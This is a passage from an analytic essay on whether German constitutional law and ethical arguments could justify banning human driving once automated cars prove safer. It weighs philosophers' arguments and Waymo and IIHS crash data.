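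She could also argue that the state has to protect her from the insurer. Böning and Canny wrote that this duty arises when a private party does something that would violate the constitution if the state did it, but that lawmakers breach the duty only if their conduct is "fundamentally ineffective" in protecting people's rights. This is hard to show, and it would be harder still if a ban on human driving were itself constitutional. She would probably do better to campaign for a legal cap on the surcharge, which fits Di Fabio's remark that society has to decide.

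The same high threshold makes it unlikely that Article 2(2) *requires* a ban on human driving. Böning and Canny cited compulsory seat belts as one way the state has met its duty to protect life, and the state has many other ways to make roads safer.

### What German law requires now

German law permits automated driving without requiring anyone to use it. Since late July 2021, fully automated vehicles have been allowed to drive regularly in public traffic within designated operating areas, according to Audi's *Sleeping while Driving into the Weekend* (2022). The bill that became the Autonomous Driving Act essentially covered levels 4 and 5, according to a submission to a Bundestag (2021) committee hearing. The Act imposes duties on manufacturers, vehicle owners and remote supervisors, but none on people who prefer to drive themselves. Kizilirmak writes in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026)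 that Germany already allows robotaxis in principle, subject to a permit procedure.

EU law governs the approval of new cars, so Germany would probably need European legislation to limit manufacturers to building autonomous ones. Böning and Canny noted that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights might then apply in place of Germany's Basic Law.

No German law contradicts the government's 2017 promise that nobody may be forced to use automated driving systems. But the cabinet that made the promise left office in March 2018, and the 2021 Act did not turn it into a right that drivers can enforce. If parliament made automated driving compulsory, the commuter would have to base her case on the constitution.

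## Whether safer automated cars would justify a ban on human driving

If parliament banned human driving, judges would have to weigh the lives saved against the burden on drivers. Lawyers and philosophers outside the German courts have debated that trade-off since 2016. Their arguments are relevant to rule 6, but none of them seems to have written in response to it. Michael Dorf, an American law professor, published his case for a ban in early October 2016, just after the Di Fabio commission began work, and the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard wrote theirs before the commission reported. Two later works, one by Müller and Gogoll and one by William Ratoff, do not list the commission's report in their references.

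### The case for a ban

In *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (Verdict, 2016), Dorf weighed the lives a ban on human driving would save against what people would lose. Almost 40,000 people died on American roads in 2015. Dorf imagined a time, perhaps twenty years away, when automated cars dominate the roads and are ten or even a hundred times safer than human drivers. The losses he considered were the fun of driving, the "retro chic" of steering an old car, and the anxiety of people afraid to let a machine drive. He took the anxiety most seriously, because nobody makes people who fear flying take a plane, although flying is safer than driving. But he thought that saving tens of thousands of lives a year clearly outweighed all of these losses.

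Dorf also considered whether this is the right way to decide. The law lets people climb mountains, and it requires only that a car be "safe enough", not that everyone buy the safest one on the market. He replied that this standard rises with technology, since nobody would now accept a new car without indicator lights just because drivers can signal by hand. The libertarian argument is strongest for risks that people take only with their own lives, whereas a human driver endangers people in other cars. In a companion blog post, *Self-Driving Cars, Equal Protection, and Federalism*, Dorf (2016) suggested that human driving might survive in amusement parks.

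Sparrow and Howard (2017) base their whole case on the danger to others. They argue that it is unethical to sell automated cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once automated cars endanger third parties less. A person who drove would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Like a drunk driver, she would expose others to a risk that isn't necessary for the benefits of car travel.

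Sparrow and Howard pointed out that an automated car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, because young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes. Forcing careful drivers to use it would raise their own risk to lower other people's. They expected engineers to solve this problem quickly, and thought that governments should in any case choose the policy that leads to the fewest deaths. They did not expect an immediate ban, because people keep their cars for about ten years. They thought it more plausible that a law would require new cars to have no manual option, or forbid people to steer a car that can drive itself. The second law would create the duty to use the automated mode that the commission calls questionable in rule 6.

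Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also concluded that human-driven cars should be banned from regular traffic once automated ones are significantly safer. Because they expected car lovers to resist the ban, they also proposed a way to reconcile it with many people's fondness for driving. They argued that the risk of driving is not negligible, and that people accept such risks only if they get some compensation. If the compensation is the mobility that traffic gives everyone, the argument for a ban follows easily, because automated cars would provide the same mobility with less risk.

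Bhargava and Berkey gave the most detailed version of the argument in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They assumed that automated cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes equally well and endanger others less. They argued that driving would then be wrong for the same reason as drunk driving. In their view, people must not choose a significantly riskier means to an end if a safer one works as well and is at most modestly more burdensome. They would count even a 5 or 10 per cent higher risk of death or serious injury as significant. They considered losing the pleasure of driving only a modest burden, and people could still drive on private roads and racetracks.

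They compared a ban with compulsory vaccination and found the ban easier to justify, because it does not intrude on anyone's body and it reduces a risk people already face instead of adding a new one. The second reason holds only if the automated car is safer for the person who has to use it, which it may not be for Sparrow and Howard's careful commuter. Bhargava and Berkey would first ban only the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads, because many people could not afford to replace the car they own.

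Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, defended a right to drive but reached almost the same practical result. He tried to derive the right from less controversial ones, such as freedom of movement, and failed. This counts against the suggestion in CleanTechnica that a right to drive might follow from the German guarantee of free movement. Kranak then justified the right by its consequences, but limited it to non-public roads because of the risks to non-drivers and the damage to property. Such a right would protect racing enthusiasts but not commuters. His abstract does not mention the commission.

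### Ratoff's argument from the harm principle

William Ratoff (2022) argued that a law making automated driving compulsory would be wrong even if automated cars were safer, affordable and widely available. His argument has two premises:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
2. Someone who drives herself on public roads instead of using an automated car does not violate anyone's rights.
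3. Therefore, the state may not make people use automated cars.

The first premise is Mill's harm principle, with "harm" meaning a violation of rights. Ratoff chose this reading because a broader one would let the state forbid a divorce that makes the other spouse suffer. He defended the premise by arguing that rights normally override the greater good. His example was that the state may not confiscate 99.9 per cent of Jeff Bezos's property, even if doing so would make the world better. He used this argument to answer Dorf, who added up benefits and losses.

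Ratoff's first premise is much stronger than the commission's position, which leaves lawmakers to weigh freedom against safety. German constitutional law requires only that restrictions of freedom be proportionate, so a German lawyer could reject the premise without rejecting the commission's rule 6.

In support of the second premise, Ratoff argued that his opponents must name the right that a driver violates. One candidate, from Sparrow and Howard's argument, is a right not to be exposed to unnecessary risks. Ratoff accepted that people have some such right, since it explains why drunk driving is wrong. But someone who jogs on the pavement instead of a treadmill at home might knock a pedestrian over, and nobody thinks she violates the pedestrian's rights. He concluded that the right protects people only against *significant* unnecessary risks.

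To show that human driving stays below this threshold, he compared it with a drive for pleasure. Suppose a human driver exposes others to a risk X on a trip, and an automated car would expose them to a smaller risk Y.

- A man who goes for a spin when he could have watched television adds the whole of X.
- A commuter who steers when she could have let the car drive adds only X minus Y.

Ratoff compared a commuter who drives himself when he could use a safer automated car with a man who goes for a pleasure drive when he could stay at home. The commuter's choice adds less risk to others, because the automated car would also have carried some risk. So if the commuter violates other people's rights, the pleasure driver must violate them too. Ratoff found it obvious that the pleasure driver does nothing wrong, and concluded that the commuter doesn't either.

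The subtraction is correct, but one can dispute the argument at two points. Bhargava and Berkey deny that the pleasure drive is harmless. They accept that driving on public roads just for pleasure is often wrong already, and think that present norms don't take the danger to others seriously enough. Most people would find this hard to believe, but it is consistent, and it removes the case that Ratoff's comparison depends on.

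The other weak point is Ratoff's definition of an unnecessary risk as one that people could avoid by doing something else with the same benefits. Ratoff treated watching television and going for a drive as two ways of enjoying oneself, and his comparison works only if one accepts that description. Television does not offer the pleasure of driving, so the risk of a pleasure drive may be necessary to its purpose. A commuter who only wants to get to work would lose nothing by letting the car drive, so the risk she adds by driving herself is unnecessary, even though it is smaller.

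Ratoff also answered the objection that his argument would legalise drunk driving and speeding. He replied that these add far more risk than choosing to drive manually. He cited the 10,497 Americans who died in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2016, 28 per cent of all road deaths, and the danger of driving at 150 miles per hour. But the number of deaths does not measure how much riskier a drunk driver is than a sober one, and hardly anyone drives at 150. Speed limits also forbid driving slightly too fast, which adds much less risk. Ratoff's reply therefore needs measurements of these risks, which he did not give.

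Even if Ratoff's argument succeeds, it limits only what the state may do. Like the commission, he left open whether people have a moral duty to let the car drive.

### Small risks and large totals

Ratoff used American figures for 2014 to show how small the risk of a single drive is. That year 32,675 people died on the roads, and vehicles travelled 3,026 billion miles. His paper gives this as one death per 1.08 million miles, but the correct result is one per 92.6 million. He probably misread the usual form of the statistic, 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. The correct figure strengthens his point, because the real risk is about 86 times smaller than the one he printed.

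The same risk looks very different depending on how much driving one counts. In the table's last column, automated cars are assumed, for illustration, to prevent 80 per cent of the deaths.

| Driving counted | Expected deaths | Deaths that automation would prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trip of 10 miles | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 11.6 million |
| 10,000 miles a year for 50 years | 1 in 185 | 1 in 232 |
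| All American driving in 2014 | 32,675 | about 26,000 |

The risk of a death on one ten-mile trip is tiny, but Americans drove the equivalent of about 300 billion such trips in 2014, enough for tens of thousands of deaths. The first row seems to matter most for Ratoff's question, which was whether one driver on one trip wrongs anybody. Dorf needed the last row because he asked which law would be best, and a law applies to every trip.

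The middle row, a 1 in 185 chance of a death over a lifetime, is harder to reconcile with Ratoff's argument. He wrote, correctly, that most people never harm anyone by driving, but that chance is not obviously trivial. However, the figures include drivers who kill only themselves, and those deaths do not count under the harm principle. The figures also average over drunk and sober drivers, so they overstate the danger a careful driver poses to others.

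### How much safer automated cars are

The best evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In September 2026 it reported that its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles through June than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. For the most serious crashes, Waymo put the reduction at 95 per cent (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). The difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026), which matters for the harm principle because they are the third parties whom drivers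 endanger most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result in July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 per cent, according to Streetsblog NYC's *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results differed in Austin, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautioned that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human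 drivers.

Nobody can yet tell how many deaths automated cars would prevent. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles first. At the 2014 death rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison, but about eleven in a billion.

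Koopman pointed out that most of the miles also come from places with good driving conditions, such as Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. A German commuter would need evidence about motorways and icy village streets. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars, *Fortune* reported that month. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States. The evidence therefore supports a claim about robotaxis in selected American cities much better than it supports a law for every road in Germany.

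### Steering compared with drinking

One can use these figures to test Ratoff's reply about drunk driving. In case-control studies for the US road safety agency, researchers compared drivers who had crashed with others on the same roads. They found that a driver with 0.08 per cent alcohol in her blood, the limit in most American states, is roughly 2.7 to 4 times as likely to crash as a sober one. At 0.05 per cent, the general limit in Germany, she is about 1.4 to 2 times as likely.

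Waymo's ratio of 5.6 is higher than any of these, which seems to support the comparison with drunk robots. But Ratoff's argument concerns the *amount* of risk a person adds, and a ratio does not measure that. If X is again the ordinary risk of a human driver, the amounts are:

| Choice | Risk added |
| --- | --- |
| Steering when the car could drive itself | 0.82X |
| Driving at 0.05 per cent instead of sober | about 0.4X to 1X |
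| Driving at 0.08 per cent instead of sober | about 1.7X to 3X |

Ratoff is right at the American alcohol limit, where drinking adds at least twice as much risk as steering. Better automated cars would not change this, because even a perfect one could remove no more than X. At the German limit, drinking and steering add about the same risk. The comparison is rough, because the alcohol studies did not count only injury crashes and Waymo's human benchmark includes some drunk drivers. Even so, Germany fines people for adding a risk of this size, so it is difficult to argue that steering would add too little risk to regulate. A defender of human driving would do better to argue that a ban would burden people more than having to stay sober does.

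### Whether a ban is needed

A ban would be hard to justify if most of the benefit came without one. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, writing in the *New York Times* in December 2025, estimated that automating 30 per cent of cars might prevent 40 per cent of crashes. He compared the situation to a medical trial stopped early because the treatment works so well, according to *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Slotkin said that enough people die on American roads every day to fill a plane.

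Automating 30 per cent of cars can prevent more than 30 per cent of crashes, because most collisions involve two cars and it can be enough if one of them reacts well. If cars meet at random, at least one of the two is automated in 51 per cent of encounters. If an automated car's presence makes a crash 82 per cent less likely, as in Waymo's data, automation prevents 42 per cent of two-car crashes, close to Slotkin's figure of 40 per cent.

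| Share of cars automated | Two-car crashes prevented | Crashes prevented that involve only one car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 42% | 25% |
| 50% | 62% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 100% | 82% | 82% |

On this simple model, a law forcing the last tenth of drivers to switch would prevent hardly any more collisions between cars. It would still reduce collisions with pedestrians, because each driver who switches reduces those by the same amount (last column).

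Bhargava and Berkey relied on a contrary estimate, from a European Commission document, that automated cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 per cent of traffic, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. The gains grow faster at higher shares because connected cars can coordinate with one another only when there are enough of them. If this is right, the last human drivers prevent a large benefit, which strengthens the case for a ban. Waymo's results support Slotkin's side, because its cars achieved their safety gains while sharing the road almost entirely with human drivers.

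Several recent writers want many more automated cars without a ban on human driving. In The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, Kelsey Piper argued that the government can allow something good without requiring it. She was responding partly to a fear of compulsion, which she thought made people oppose the technology. In a poll for The Argument, 41 per cent of Americans wanted their town to ban self-driving cars and 28 per cent wanted to allow them. Piper would let responsible people keep driving but take licences away more readily from repeat drunk drivers and from elderly people who are no longer safe. These are the drivers who add the most risk. Courts now hesitate to take licences away because someone without one may be unable to get to work, and an automated car would solve that problem.

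The Streetsblog NYC opinion piece called for pilot programmes, public reporting and clear safety benchmarks. Bhargava and Berkey listed tax credits for automated cars, an extra tax on human-driven ones and state buy-backs of old cars, though they saw these as steps towards a ban. A high enough tax could itself create the practical inescapability criticised in rule 6.

Others doubt that automated cars should be the main way to make roads safer. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, criticised the "wide-eyed boosters" who expect the cars to make roads safe if regulators do not obstruct them. The New Republic recommended roundabouts, street lighting and stricter enforcement of speed limits, which are cheap and proven. It also noted that fewer than 4,000 robotaxis operate in the United States, among 285 million registered vehicles, and cited an S&P Global Mobility forecast that automated vehicles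 will make up only 0.5 per cent of the American light-vehicle market in 2035. If that forecast is even roughly right, a ban on human driving in the 2030s would leave almost all drivers without a car they could legally use.
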